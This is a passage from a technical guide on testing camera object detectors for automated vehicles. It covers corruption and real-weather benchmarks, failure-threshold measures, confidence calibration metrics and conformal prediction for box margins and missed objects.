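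Passing a stability test proves much less, as *MarMot* (2023) points out for tests of this kind in general. For example, the detector above that misses three of ten objects and mislabels one might return the same seven boxes with the same labels after the tester adds light rain to the image. A stability test would match all seven new boxes to the old ones and report 100%. The detector still gets only six of the ten objects right, and the calculation leaves out the three it misses. A detector that returns an empty list for every image would also score as perfectly stable.

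Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured how far consistency and correctness can diverge in classifiers. They applied six mild changes, such as a slight rotation or blur, to retinal scans. One network labelled only 62.9% of the scans correctly, but on average it kept its label under 91.3% of the changes. It recognised just 12% of the scans with drusen, a kind of deposit in the retina, and its wrong labels for these were as stable as its other labels. This was partly because drusen were rare in the training data. A detector trained on few wheelchair users could plausibly be wrong about them just as consistently.

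Instability isn't always bad. If a brighter image lets the detector find a pedestrian it had missed, stability falls and correctness rises. A constant score can also hide real changes. Suppose a detector correctly finds six of ten objects in clear weather, and fog makes it miss two of those but find two others. Recall stays at 6/10, but the two lost objects may be the closest to the vehicle.

The solution is to report both properties, as *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (2025) does for networks that estimate distance from a single image. Where annotations exist, a tester can also sort the objects into those the detector got right both times, lost, gained, or got wrong both times. In the fog example, these counts are 4, 2, 2 and 2. The last group contains the errors that a stability test accepts.

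### A minimum set of numbers to report

A result is only interpretable together with its settings. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a scouting robot, plans to declare the class, the confidence threshold, the IoU threshold and the evaluator's matching procedure. A vehicle test should add the rules for small and hidden objects and state whether each average is over objects, images or classes. With these settings fixed, the tester should report at least the following numbers for the clean images and for every degraded condition:

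1. AP50 and the average over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, under separate names, for each class and as mAP.
2. True positives, false positives and false negatives for each class at the vehicle's confidence threshold, with the resulting precision and recall.
3. The share of objects located regardless of label, and the label accuracy among them, with the counts behind both (7 of 10 and 6 of 7 in the example).
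4. The number of misplaced boxes, duplicates and background detections at the same threshold.
5. Recall for each size group, and for partly hidden objects separately.
6. For each degraded condition, the number of objects that the detector got right both times, lost, gained, and got wrong both times compared with the clean images.

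## Testing camera detectors under bad weather and degraded images

Detectors can take the same kind of corruption test as classifiers. For a vehicle, the hard parts are choosing conditions that it will actually meet and finding out whether simulated weather predicts performance in real weather. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the corruptions from the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer intends the automated driving system to operate.
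2. Set the severities of each corruption, in physical units such as metres of visibility where possible.
3. Run the detector on the clean images and on every corrupted copy, with the same settings.
4. Score each corruption and severity separately before averaging anything.
5. Compare the results with those on real images of bad weather.

### Choosing the corruptions

Suppose a manufacturer wants to run a shuttle bus day and night in a northern city. The bus's camera will be exposed to rain, snow and low sun. Dirt will stick to the lens, the focus may drift, and a loose cable may scramble part of the image. A ready-made list of image corruptions probably won't include all of these problems, and it will include some that the bus never encounters.

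One way to find the gaps is to sort the list by cause. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, classify each degradation by where it arises and by how it looks in the image. They distinguish four causes:

| Where the degradation arises | Examples |
|---|---|
| Environment | Fog, snow, frost, dirt or droplets on the lens |
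| Sensor and optics | Noise, defocus, motion blur |
| Image processing | Compression, wrong white balance, wrong brightness |
| Data transfer and hardware | Memory faults, a broken sensor, a damaged cable |

None of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C come from the last row of the table. Becker and colleagues ran YOLOv10 on 5,000 COCO images with degradations from three toolkits, one of which simulates camera and hardware faults. These faults caused abrupt failures that the usual corruptions didn't reproduce.

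The cause of blur matters even when the results look alike, because it determines which parts of the image are affected. Defocus depends on an object's distance, and motion blur depends on how fast the object moves across the picture while the shutter is open. Smoothing by the camera's software is often uniform across the image. Simulated Gaussian blur is also uniform, so a detector that works well under it may still miss a cyclist crossing in front of the vehicle at dusk.

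Bad conditions also occur together, such as rain at night, but testing every combination would require far more images. Applying 15 corruptions at five severities turns 5,000 images into 375,000, and including every ordered pair of corruptions at a single severity would add more than a million. The order matters because blur smooths out noise already in the image but not noise added afterward. It makes more sense to pick a few combinations that the bus will encounter and to state the order in which the software applies the corruptions.

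### Averaging over corruptions

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus et al., 2019) introduced the first widely used corruption benchmark for detectors. It applies the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at five severities to three existing test sets, producing Pascal-C and COCO-C, which contain everyday photographs, and Cityscapes-C, which contains street scenes. Most of the corruptions don't move objects, so the original bounding boxes still serve as ground truth.

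Their main score is the mean performance under corruption (mPC):

$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{15 \times 5}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5} P_{c,s}$$

Here $P_{c,s}$ is the detector's score under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, so the mPC is the plain average of 75 scores. The score is AP50 on Pascal-C and the average over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 on the other two. Unlike the mean corruption error for classifiers, the mPC doesn't divide by the errors of a reference model. The relative performance under corruption (rPC) compares it with the clean score:

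$$\text{rPC} = \frac{\text{mPC}}{P_\text{clean}}$$

Michaelis and colleagues obtained these results for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone:

| Test images | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-C | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| COCO-C | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Cityscapes-C | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |

The detector scored almost the same on clean images from COCO and Cityscapes, but it kept half of its score on the corrupted images in COCO-C and only a third on those in Cityscapes-C. Michaelis and colleagues suggest that the many small objects in Cityscapes explain the difference. Testing on everyday photographs can therefore make a detector look much more robust than it would be on a street.

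Enlarging the backbone helped more on corrupted images than improving the later stages of the detector. Replacing the ResNet-50 backbone with the largest one in the comparison raised the clean COCO score by 5.0 points and the mPC by 5.2. Keeping ResNet-50 and switching to Cascade R-CNN, which refines its boxes in several stages, raised the clean score by 4.1 points but the mPC by only 1.9. Later processing can't recover much if fog has already ruined the features that the backbone extracts.

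The rPC is easy to misread because a detector can raise it by doing worse on clean images. Michaelis and colleagues also trained Faster R-CNN on images that they had repainted in the style of random paintings, which discourages the network from relying on texture. On Cityscapes, the three versions scored as follows:

| Training images | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |
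| Repainted only | 28.5 | 14.7 | 51.5% |
| Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47.4% |

The detector trained only on repainted images has the highest rPC, but the one trained on both kinds scores better on clean and corrupted images. As with the relative mCE, the ratio matters less for a vehicle than the scores used to compute it.

Averaging also hides the conditions in which a detector fails. Suppose one detector scores 40, 38, 34, 20 and 8 as fog thickens, while another scores 28 at every severity. Both average 28, but the first is better in light fog and nearly useless in the thickest. The tester should therefore publish the score for each corruption and severity alongside the mPC, and can exclude from the average any corruption outside the operational design domain.

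### Reporting the worst corruption

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* avoids averaging by taking the worst result. Its detection benchmark, DetecBench, defines a generalisation measure for each severity $s$:

$$\text{GAM}_s = \min_c\ \text{mAP}_{c,s}$$

Its 4,087 evaluations of 61 detectors also include adversarial attacks. It uses the ImageNet-C corruptions and eight from a newer set of "3D" corruptions. Some of the 3D corruptions account for scene depth, so fog hides a distant car more than a near one.

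At severity 3, all 61 detectors had a very low worst-case score. Under most corruptions they scored reasonably, although well below their results on clean images, but they failed almost completely under two kinds of simulated motion blur and the depth-based fog. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* keeps these corruptions in the measure because they are realistic. That is a fair reason, but when every detector scores near zero, the measure is no longer useful for comparing them. The simulation may also have made the objects unrecognisable. Before attributing the failures to the detectors, a tester should show people a sample of the images and count how many of the annotated objects they can still find.

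Detectors with a higher clean mAP generally had a better worst-case score. Backbones built on transformers, a network design that relates distant parts of an image, clearly did better than most convolutional ones, though ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional backbone, came close. The number of parameters mattered only moderately. These findings agree with the 2019 result that robustness depends heavily on the backbone. However, even the best detectors had a low GAM, so a high clean mAP can leave much of a detector's robustness untested.

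### What a severity level means

A severity of 3 has no fixed meaning. Becker and colleagues measured how much each level changes an image, using several standard measures of image quality. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) reflects the difference in pixel values, in decibels, and a lower value means a stronger degradation. LPIPS compares what a trained neural network extracts from the two images, and a higher value means a stronger degradation. For Gaussian blur in two toolkits, they found:

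| Severity | PSNR, ImageNet-C style | PSNR, image-quality toolkit | LPIPS, ImageNet-C style | LPIPS, image-quality toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 | 50.0 | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 35.6 | 0.316 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 22.9 | 27.4 | 0.402 | 0.161 |
| 4 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 0.462 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 0.544 | 0.491 |

By both measures, level 1 in the ImageNet-C style is about as strong as level 3 in the other toolkit. But SSIM, a third measure that compares local structure, changes by 0.003 at the first and 0.081 at the second. No single image-quality score can therefore put all severities on one scale.

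Severity levels can be out of order even within a toolkit. ImageNet-C's frost is weaker at level 4 than at level 3 by PSNR and SSIM, although LPIPS rises slightly. In the image-quality toolkit, several degradations, including one called "color shift", produced no measurable change at any level, so any detector would pass them perfectly. Elastic transform warps the picture, which moves the objects but leaves the annotated boxes in place, so a detector that correctly locates a displaced car can lose points.

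Corruptions that change pixel values more are not necessarily harder for a detector. Michaelis and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN did slightly better on Pascal-C under corruptions that changed pixel values more, with a correlation of 0.45. Fog and brightness alter the whole image but preserve outlines, whereas impulse noise changes only a few pixels but greatly impairs detection. Measuring pixel changes is a good way to catch a faulty severity scale, but measuring difficulty requires running the detector.

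Physical units make a severity much easier to interpret. In the usual model of fog, an object at distance $d$ keeps a share $t$ of its original contrast:

$$t = e^{-\beta d}$$

where $\beta$ describes the density of the fog. By the usual definition, visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, or about $3/\beta$. Foggy Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes with carefully simulated fog, uses three densities. Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on all of them, after training it on the ordinary Cityscapes images:

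| $\beta$ (per metre) | Approximate visibility | Contrast left at 50 m | AP | Share of clean AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear | 100% | 36.4 | 100% |
| 0.005 | 600 m | 78% | 30.2 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 61% | 25.1 | 69% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 37% | 18.7 | 51% |

A manufacturer can compare such a table with the visibility in a weather report, which is impossible with a label like "fog, severity 3". The tester can also score objects within 50 metres separately, because the vehicle may soon have to brake for them and distant cars obscured by fog should not dominate the result.

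### Raising the severity until the first failure

Five fixed severities show how a detector performs at five points, but not where it starts to fail. It may also hold up well until the highest level and collapse just beyond it. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, instead raise the strength of a simulated condition from 0 to 1 until the detector's output changes. They call the strength at that point the first failure coefficient (FFC):

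$$\text{FFC}(x) = \min\{\, i : M(\phi(x,i)) \not\approx M(x) \,\}$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $\phi(x,i)$ is the same image with the condition added at strength $i$, and $M$ is the detector. Two outputs agree if they have the same label and their boxes overlap by more than a set amount. The average over all test images is the average first failure coefficient (AFFC).

The software tries strengths of 0%, 2.5%, 5% and so on, stops at the first disagreement and records that strength. This takes up to 41 runs for each image and condition. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the remaining range, would need only about six, but it works only if a detector that has failed once keeps failing at every higher strength. Pettersen and Zhu don't know whether this holds. In their simulated snow, average confidence dropped sharply between 0% and 2.5% and then recovered, which suggests that it may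 not. In that case, a binary search could miss the early failure and report a much higher limit.

One study tested four detectors on 100 images, 60 from dashcams and 40 from COCO, under fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightening and darkening. The overall AFFC was 71.9% for Faster R-CNN, 43.5% for YOLOv11s and 43.0% for YOLOv5s. A model labelled Detectron2 in the study scored 39.6%, but that figure is hard to interpret because Detectron2 is a software library containing many detectors.

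The idea is useful, but the definition has three problems for a vehicle.

The FFC covers only one object per image, because the experiment used the detector's best detection and ignored the rest. Suppose an image shows a near car, a cyclist and a distant pedestrian, and the detector loses them at fog strengths of 0.80, 0.45 and 0.25. If the detector is most confident in the car throughout, the FFC is 0.80, although the pedestrian was lost at 0.25. The FFC can also record a failure when the detector has lost nothing. If light haze makes the detector slightly more confident in a second car than in the first, the best detection switches to the second car, which counts as a failure even though the detector still finds both. This might explain some of the very low scores, such as the two YOLO models' 0.24 and 0.25 under brightening.

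The definition also compares the detector's output with its own output on clean images instead of with ground truth, so it measures stability rather than correctness. Faster R-CNN scored 1.00 under brightening with a standard deviation of zero, which means that its best detection didn't change on any of the 100 images, though those detections may have been wrong.

The third problem is how Pettersen and Zhu interpret the average. Faster R-CNN had an AFFC of 0.70 in fog, from which they conclude that relying on it is dangerous when fog exceeds 70%. But an average first failure is not a safe limit, because many images fail below it. With the reported standard deviation of 0.184, a normal distribution would put half of the failures below 0.70 and 5% below

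$$0.70 - 1.645 \times 0.184 \approx 0.40$$

For YOLOv11s, with a mean of 0.611 and a standard deviation of 0.275, the same calculation gives about 0.16. These figures are rough because strength can't go below 0 or above 1 and the real distribution may be lopsided. The tester can instead read the fifth percentile directly from the individual values, although with 100 images it depends on only about five failures. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that a safe threshold may need to account for the standard deviation. They also acknowledge the limit of one object per image and the need to translate strength into visibility or rainfall.

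All three problems have a fairly simple remedy. For each annotated object $k$, the tester can record

$$F_k = \min\{\, i : \text{no correct detection matches object } k \text{ at strength } i \,\}$$

using the vehicle's confidence threshold. An object that the detector misses in clear weather gets an $F_k$ of 0. The tester then plots the share of objects with $F_k$ above each strength, separately for each class and distance. From this plot, the manufacturer can read the strength up to which the detector keeps, say, 95% of the pedestrians within 50 metres. The tester must count false detections separately, since no annotated object corresponds to them.

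### Testing in real fog, rain, snow and darkness

Real images avoid the question of whether the simulation is realistic, but they make the comparison with clear weather harder. Mahin, Das and colleagues studied real conditions in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026). They trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K, a large set of driving videos, using 12,424 images. They then tested them on clear BDD100K images and on fog, rain, snow and night images from ACDC, another driving dataset. The scores below are mAP50 over cars, buses, trucks and people:

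| Detector | Clear | Average in the four conditions | Share kept | Loss in fog | Loss in rain | Loss in snow | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 43.7 | 73% | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 50.1 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 50.9 | 75% | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 45.0 | 80% | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 28.0 | 19.2 | 69% | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

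Mahin and colleagues use the term Weather Robustness Index for the share of its clear-weather performance that a detector keeps in bad weather. Like the rPC, the index can rank a less accurate detector higher. Faster R-CNN has the highest index, but YOLO11m has a higher mAP50 in all four conditions. DETR comes last, which seems to conflict with the good results for transformers in DetecBench. However, DETR's clear-weather score of 28.0 suggests that the common training settings suited it badly, so this result is weak evidence about transformers in general.

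Darkness was the hardest condition for every detector, but the mAP losses of 50% to 63% depend heavily on rare classes. The night images contain 2,000 cars and 829 people but only 57 buses and 22 trucks, and mAP gives each class the same weight. YOLO11m's AP for trucks fell from 63.4 in clear weather to 5.7 at night, when it detected 5 of the 22 trucks, a recall of 23%. Even if the trucks were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for that recall would be about 10% to 43%. Averaged over cars and people alone, YOLO11m's loss at night is 27% instead of 54%. This is still a serious loss, with recall for people falling from 55% to 36%.

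In fog, YOLO11m's average shows no loss, although its AP for people fell by 10%. A rise in its AP for buses, from 62.3 to 69.3, offset part of that drop, but the fog images contained only 23 buses. The loss formula also replaces any improvement with zero, so readers of the summary can't see that the average score rose. Per-class results with object counts would reveal both effects.

It is also unclear how much of the change is due to weather, because the clear and bad-weather images come from different datasets, with different streets, cameras and annotators. For instance, if vehicles appear larger in ACDC's images, this could hide some of the loss caused by fog. A better test would use the same camera on the same route in clear and bad weather, and would include a record of the visibility. YOLO11m had no overall loss in ACDC's fog, while Faster R-CNN had a 49% loss in the densest simulated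 fog. These results don't contradict each other, because the two fogs may differ greatly in density.

Mahin and colleagues also measured calibration, counting a detection as correct if its label was right and its IoU exceeded 0.50. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the three YOLO models stayed below 0.03 in every condition. ECE rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain for Faster R-CNN, and from 0.44 to 0.58 at night for DETR.

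The low values for YOLO are encouraging, but they don't prove that its confident detections are reliable. Detectors produce many boxes with confidence close to zero, and if the calculation includes them, they can hide a problem. Suppose 900 boxes have a confidence of 0.01 and are all wrong, while 100 boxes have a confidence of 0.90 and only 70 of those are right. The ECE is then

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.029$$

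although the boxes that the vehicle would act on are overconfident by 20 percentage points. Missed objects don't enter the calculation at all. YOLO11m's ECE actually improved at night, from 0.021 to 0.014, while it missed many more pedestrians.

### Whether simulated weather predicts real weather

Michaelis and colleagues argue that performance on their benchmark predicts performance under natural conditions. As evidence, they trained the three versions of Faster R-CNN, with ordinary images, repainted images or both, on clear or daytime scenes from BDD100K and tested them on its real snow and night images. The next table sets these results beside the mPC of the corresponding versions on the simulated corruptions:

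| Training images | COCO-C (simulated) | Cityscapes-C (simulated) | BDD100K snow (real) | BDD100K night (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.2 | 12.2 | 23.6 | 21.5 |
| Repainted only | 14.1 | 14.7 | 18.7 | 16.8 |
| Both | 20.4 | 17.2 | 24.2 | 22.5 |

Detectors trained on both ordinary and repainted images performed best on every test, which supports the claim. But the gain was 41% on Cityscapes-C and only about 5% at night and 3% in snow. The detector trained only on repainted images also beat the ordinary one on Cityscapes-C, whereas the ordinary one was clearly better in real snow and darkness. The order on COCO-C, which is not specific to driving, matched the order in those real conditions. Because the detectors in each column were trained on different datasets, the table can't show how well simulated snow on a BDD100K image predicts real snow in BDD100K.

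The other natural tests add little evidence. Rain in BDD100K barely lowered the ordinary detector's score, from 27.8 to 27.6, but many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads. Foggy Cityscapes, which Michaelis and colleagues also treat as a test of natural conditions, uses simulated fog. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* didn't test detectors on real bad weather. It reports a strong correlation between simulated and real conditions, but only for semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel.

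Simulated weather is therefore a good way to find weaknesses and compare versions of a detector during development, but it isn't enough to predict how many pedestrians a vehicle will miss in real snow. A manufacturer can check its own simulation on a modest number of real images:

1. Collect clear and snowy images on the same route with the vehicle's camera.
2. Add simulated snow to the clear images at several severities.
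3. Run several detectors on both sets and compare their rankings, their recall for each class and the objects they miss.
4. Choose the severity that best reproduces the real results, then check it on a different route.

If the detectors rank differently on simulated images than on real ones, adjusting the severity won't help, and the manufacturer needs a better simulation or more real images.

### Keeping the test corruptions out of training

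If a manufacturer trains its detector on fog and snow generated by the same software used for testing, the detector may learn to recognise objects behind that software's snowflakes and still fail in real snow. Michaelis and colleagues therefore forbid training on their 15 test corruptions. They cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on various distortions still did poorly on new ones.

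Pettersen and Zhu tested a detector that finds the cones around a racetrack, before and after extra training on simulated images of the seven conditions used in the test. The overall AFFC rose from 83.9% to 89.6%, and the score for sun flare from 65% to 92.5%. This may be real progress, but because the training and the test used the same simulated effects, the results can't show whether the detector got better at handling real sun flare or only became familiar with the simulated kind. In snow, the original detector scored 72.4%, and the best retrained version only 69.7%.

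Developers also need separate corruptions for choosing between versions of a detector, because repeatedly picking the version that scores best on the final test inflates that score. Michaelis and colleagues provide four: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in saturation. But speckle noise resembles the Gaussian noise in the final test, and Gaussian blur resembles its defocus blur. The taxonomy of Becker and colleagues puts each of these pairs in a single group. A stricter tester could hold back whole groups, so that if developers used any kind of blur, the part of the test that measures unfamiliar degradations would include none.

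If a vehicle has to drive in fog, it makes sense to train its detector on some fog. The developer can train on one fog simulation, and the tester can use a different one, along with real fog from roads and days that the developer has never seen.

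## Testing confidence scores and reactions to unfamiliar objects

Besides accuracy, Heindrich tested a classifier's calibration and whether its confidence drops on unfamiliar images. An automated vehicle needs both properties in its detector, because its software uses confidence scores to decide which boxes to act on, and it will eventually encounter objects outside the detector's classes, such as a mattress or a loose horse on the road.

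### Calibration error for a list of boxes

*Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) explains that calibration for a detector uses precision instead of accuracy. About 80% of the boxes with 80% confidence should match a real object of the right class. The expected calibration error (ECE) otherwise works as it does for a classifier.

Suppose a detector returns 200 boxes for a set of street images that contain 160 annotated objects:

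| Confidence bin | Boxes | Mean confidence | Correct boxes | Precision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 40 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 40 | 0.50 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 40 | 0.70 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 80 | 0.90 | 68 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{40 \times 0.05 + 40 \times 0.05 + 40 \times 0.10 + 80 \times 0.05}{200} = 0.06$$

This looks like a good result, but other choices in the test can change it a lot while the detector stays the same:

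| Change to the test | ECE |
|---|---|
| None (a correct box needs an IoU of at least 0.5) | 0.060 |
| Require an IoU of at least 0.75, which leaves 4, 10, 16 and 52 correct boxes | 0.250 |
| Keep only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.6 | 0.067 |
| Include 1,800 more boxes with a confidence of 0.01, all wrong | 0.015 |
| Add 40 objects, all of which the detector misses | 0.060 |

The last row is the most worrying for automated driving. Missed objects have no confidence score, so the ECE is the same whether the detector misses 40 of 160 objects or 80 of 200. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that post-processing strongly influences calibration, so the tester should measure the complete detector, with the same non-maximum suppression as in the vehicle.

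Average confidence cannot replace a calibration test. Khandal and Vidyarthi report that noise and blur together lowered YOLOv3's average confidence from 0.953 to 0.858, and they suggest using such a drop as a warning while driving. But the average covers only the objects the detector still reports. If it reports a car at 0.9 and a pedestrian at 0.5, the average is 0.7. If fog then causes it to miss the pedestrian, and the car's score stays the same, the average rises to 0.9.

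### Measures that take the box into account

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Suppose a detector gives a confidence of 0.7 to 100 large boxes around nearby cars and 100 small boxes around distant ones, and 80 of the large boxes and 60 of the small ones are correct. The overall precision is 0.7, so the ECE is zero, although the detector is underconfident about nearby cars and overconfident about distant ones.

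*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) introduced the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) to reveal such differences. The D-ECE sorts boxes by properties such as position and size as well as by confidence. With separate bins for large and small boxes, the D-ECE in the example is 0.10. In one of the paper's comparisons, a correction that used the box's location had a higher ECE than a single correction for the whole image (2.2% against 1.1%), although maps of the error showed that it had improved calibration across the image. However, the D-ECE needs much more data, because ten bins each for confidence, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height make 100,000 bins, most of which would be empty.

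The localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE) also takes into account how well the boxes fit. In each bin $b$, it compares the mean confidence with the precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes:

$$\text{gap}(b) = \bigl|\,\text{conf}(b) - \text{prec}(b) \times \text{IoU}(b)\,\bigr|$$

If the correct boxes in the top bin of the first example have an average IoU of 0.80, the target is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.22. The tester computes the error for each class and averages over classes, so cars don't dominate the result. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the IoU threshold for this measure is difficult to choose. A version called LaECE₀ avoids the choice by setting the threshold to zero, and the related LaACE uses the error of each box instead of grouping boxes into bins.

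These measures mix two kinds of uncertainty that a planner should react to differently. A score of 0.68 could belong to a box that certainly contains a car but fits it loosely, or to a perfectly placed box with a 32% chance of being a false alarm. For a vehicle test, it is clearer to report the ordinary calibration error and the box errors separately.

According to *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), Kuzucu and colleagues found three faults in the usual practice of reporting D-ECE next to average precision: the two scores cover different sets of detections, the results depend on the threshold, and missed objects don't count. They instead evaluated detectors only on the boxes that a deployed system would keep. Under that protocol, isotonic regression beat Cal-DETR, a detector with calibration built into its training, by more than 7 points of D-ECE on COCO. Isotonic regression is applied after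 training and takes little compute. It replaces each score with the precision observed at similar scores, without reversing their order. Developers should therefore try it before training a detector with built-in calibration.

The 2025 review notes that LaECE and LaACE do not deal with missed objects, and neither do estimators that use smooth curves instead of bins, like the one *Beyond Classification* (2023) proposes.

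*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tests the probability that a given region contains no object. Faster R-CNN and CenterNet don't output this probability, so the experiment used their confidence scores instead. For test boxes of size 1,000, where size 1 is a single pixel, both detectors had an ECE of 0.9915, nearly the worst possible value. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant, lowered it to 0.5435. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, lowered it to 0.0023.

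The correction appeared complete only for boxes of that size. On boxes of other sizes, the corrected detectors were about as badly calibrated as before. The correction may reflect little more than how often boxes of the original size are empty. A vehicle must determine whether the specific stretch of road ahead is free, and that stretch can be any size.

### Enlarging boxes with conformal prediction

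A confidence score doesn't show how many pixels a box's edges may be off. A vehicle that has to squeeze past a parked van needs to know this. The spread from Monte Carlo dropout gives one estimate, and some detectors learn to predict a variance for each edge, but neither estimate comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction adds one to any trained detector. For the left edge of a box, it works like this:

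1. Run the detector on annotated images that played no part in its training, and match its boxes to the objects. Researchers call these images the calibration set.
2. Record how many pixels the left edge of each box is off.
3. Sort the $n$ errors and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the failure rate that the tester accepts.
4. Move the left edge of every new box outward by that amount.

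With 99 errors and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 12 pixels, every left edge moves outward by 12 pixels. The guarantee holds because the error on a new object, when ranked with the 99 old errors, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the margin.

A box has four edges, and their failure rates can add up. If each edge has a failure rate of 10%, the guarantee for the whole box is only 60%. To guarantee 90% for the box, the tester has to set $\alpha$ to 0.025 for each edge. In this example, the margin is then the 98th smallest error, which makes it larger.

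Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, tested this on three driving datasets with EfficientDet, a one-stage detector that they had trained to predict a variance for each edge. They compared a fixed margin with one that grows with the predicted uncertainty. In each of 100 runs, they used a random 80% of the predictions to set the margins and the rest to check them. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1 for each edge, the guarantee was 60%:

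| Dataset | Predictions | Objects covered, fixed margin | Objects covered, scaled margin | IoU, fixed margin | IoU, scaled margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 1,589 | 75% | 72% | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| BDD | 37,189 | 74% | 72% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| CODA | 4,931 | 72% | 70% | 0.45 | 0.51 |

The enlarged boxes covered more objects than the guarantee required, probably because a badly placed box often has several wrong edges. Scaling the margin made the boxes fit better but slightly reduced coverage. However, an enlarged box that fully contains its object with an IoU of 0.43 has 2.3 times the object's area. Boxes that large could make a vehicle brake for people who are safely on the pavement.

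Higher coverage requires even larger boxes. In another experiment on KITTI, which also allowed for uncertainty about the label, Ries and colleagues halved $\alpha$ to 0.05. With the fixed margin, coverage rose from 77% to 88%, while the IoU fell from 0.68 to 0.59. The effect of a margin also depends on whether it is a fixed number of pixels or proportional to the box. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) tries both. A fixed margin of 10 pixels on each side doubles the width of a distant car that is 20 pixels wide, but adds only 10% to a near one that is 200 pixels wide.

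### Including missed objects in the guarantee

Enlarging boxes doesn't help if a pedestrian has no box. The method in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) therefore first sets the confidence threshold so that enough boxes remain. It then chooses a margin for the boxes and a set of possible labels for each one.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, apply the threshold step to missed objects. Let $\hat{R}(\tau)$ be the average share of objects per image that the detector misses at threshold $\tau$ on $n$ calibration images. The method chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

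$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The second term allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the next image. With 99 calibration images and a budget of 20%, the average on those images can be at most about 19.2%.

The definition of a missed object needs checking, because one of the measures that Andéol and colleagues propose counts boxes but ignores where they are. If an image shows ten pedestrians and the detector returns six boxes on pedestrians and four on bushes, the loss is zero. Taylor and colleagues count an object as found only if a box of the right class overlaps it enough, a definition that is much safer for a vehicle.

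The guarantee also holds only on average over images, whereas a certified bound applies to a particular image. A detector that found everything in 80% of the images and nothing in the other 20% would still meet a 20% budget.

### What a change of weather does to the guarantee

The argument about ranks requires the calibration images and later images to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Images drawn at random from one large collection meet this condition. The condition fails if the calibration images come from sunny days and the later images from a drive through fog, because the errors in fog will tend to be larger and so get high ranks more often.

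The experiment by Ries and colleagues doesn't test this. They trained a detector on BDD, tested it on CODA, and describe CODA as a test under distribution shift. But they calibrated the margins on CODA images, so the calibration and test images were still exchangeable. The result shows that conformal prediction can work with a detector outside its training domain if annotated images from the new domain are available.

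Taylor and colleagues did test a change of conditions. They took a ready-trained YOLOv8x detector and set its confidence threshold for a budget of 20% missed objects. They then used the threshold on images from BDD100K and from DAWN, a set of about 1,000 photographs of traffic in fog, rain, snow and sand:

| Test images | Source of the threshold | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
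| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 28% to 36% | Not stated |
| BDD100K, night | Night images | Within the 20% budget | 43 to 117 |
| DAWN, fog | All conditions together | 25.1% | Not stated |
| DAWN, each condition | The same condition | 18.8% to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |

With a threshold set on clear-day images, the miss rate at night exceeded the budget by 8 to 16 percentage points. A threshold set on night images restored the guarantee but produced 43 or more false alarms in every image, and no vehicle can drive with that many. The guarantee limits misses but not false alarms, so a report that gives only the miss rate can make an unusable detector look safe.

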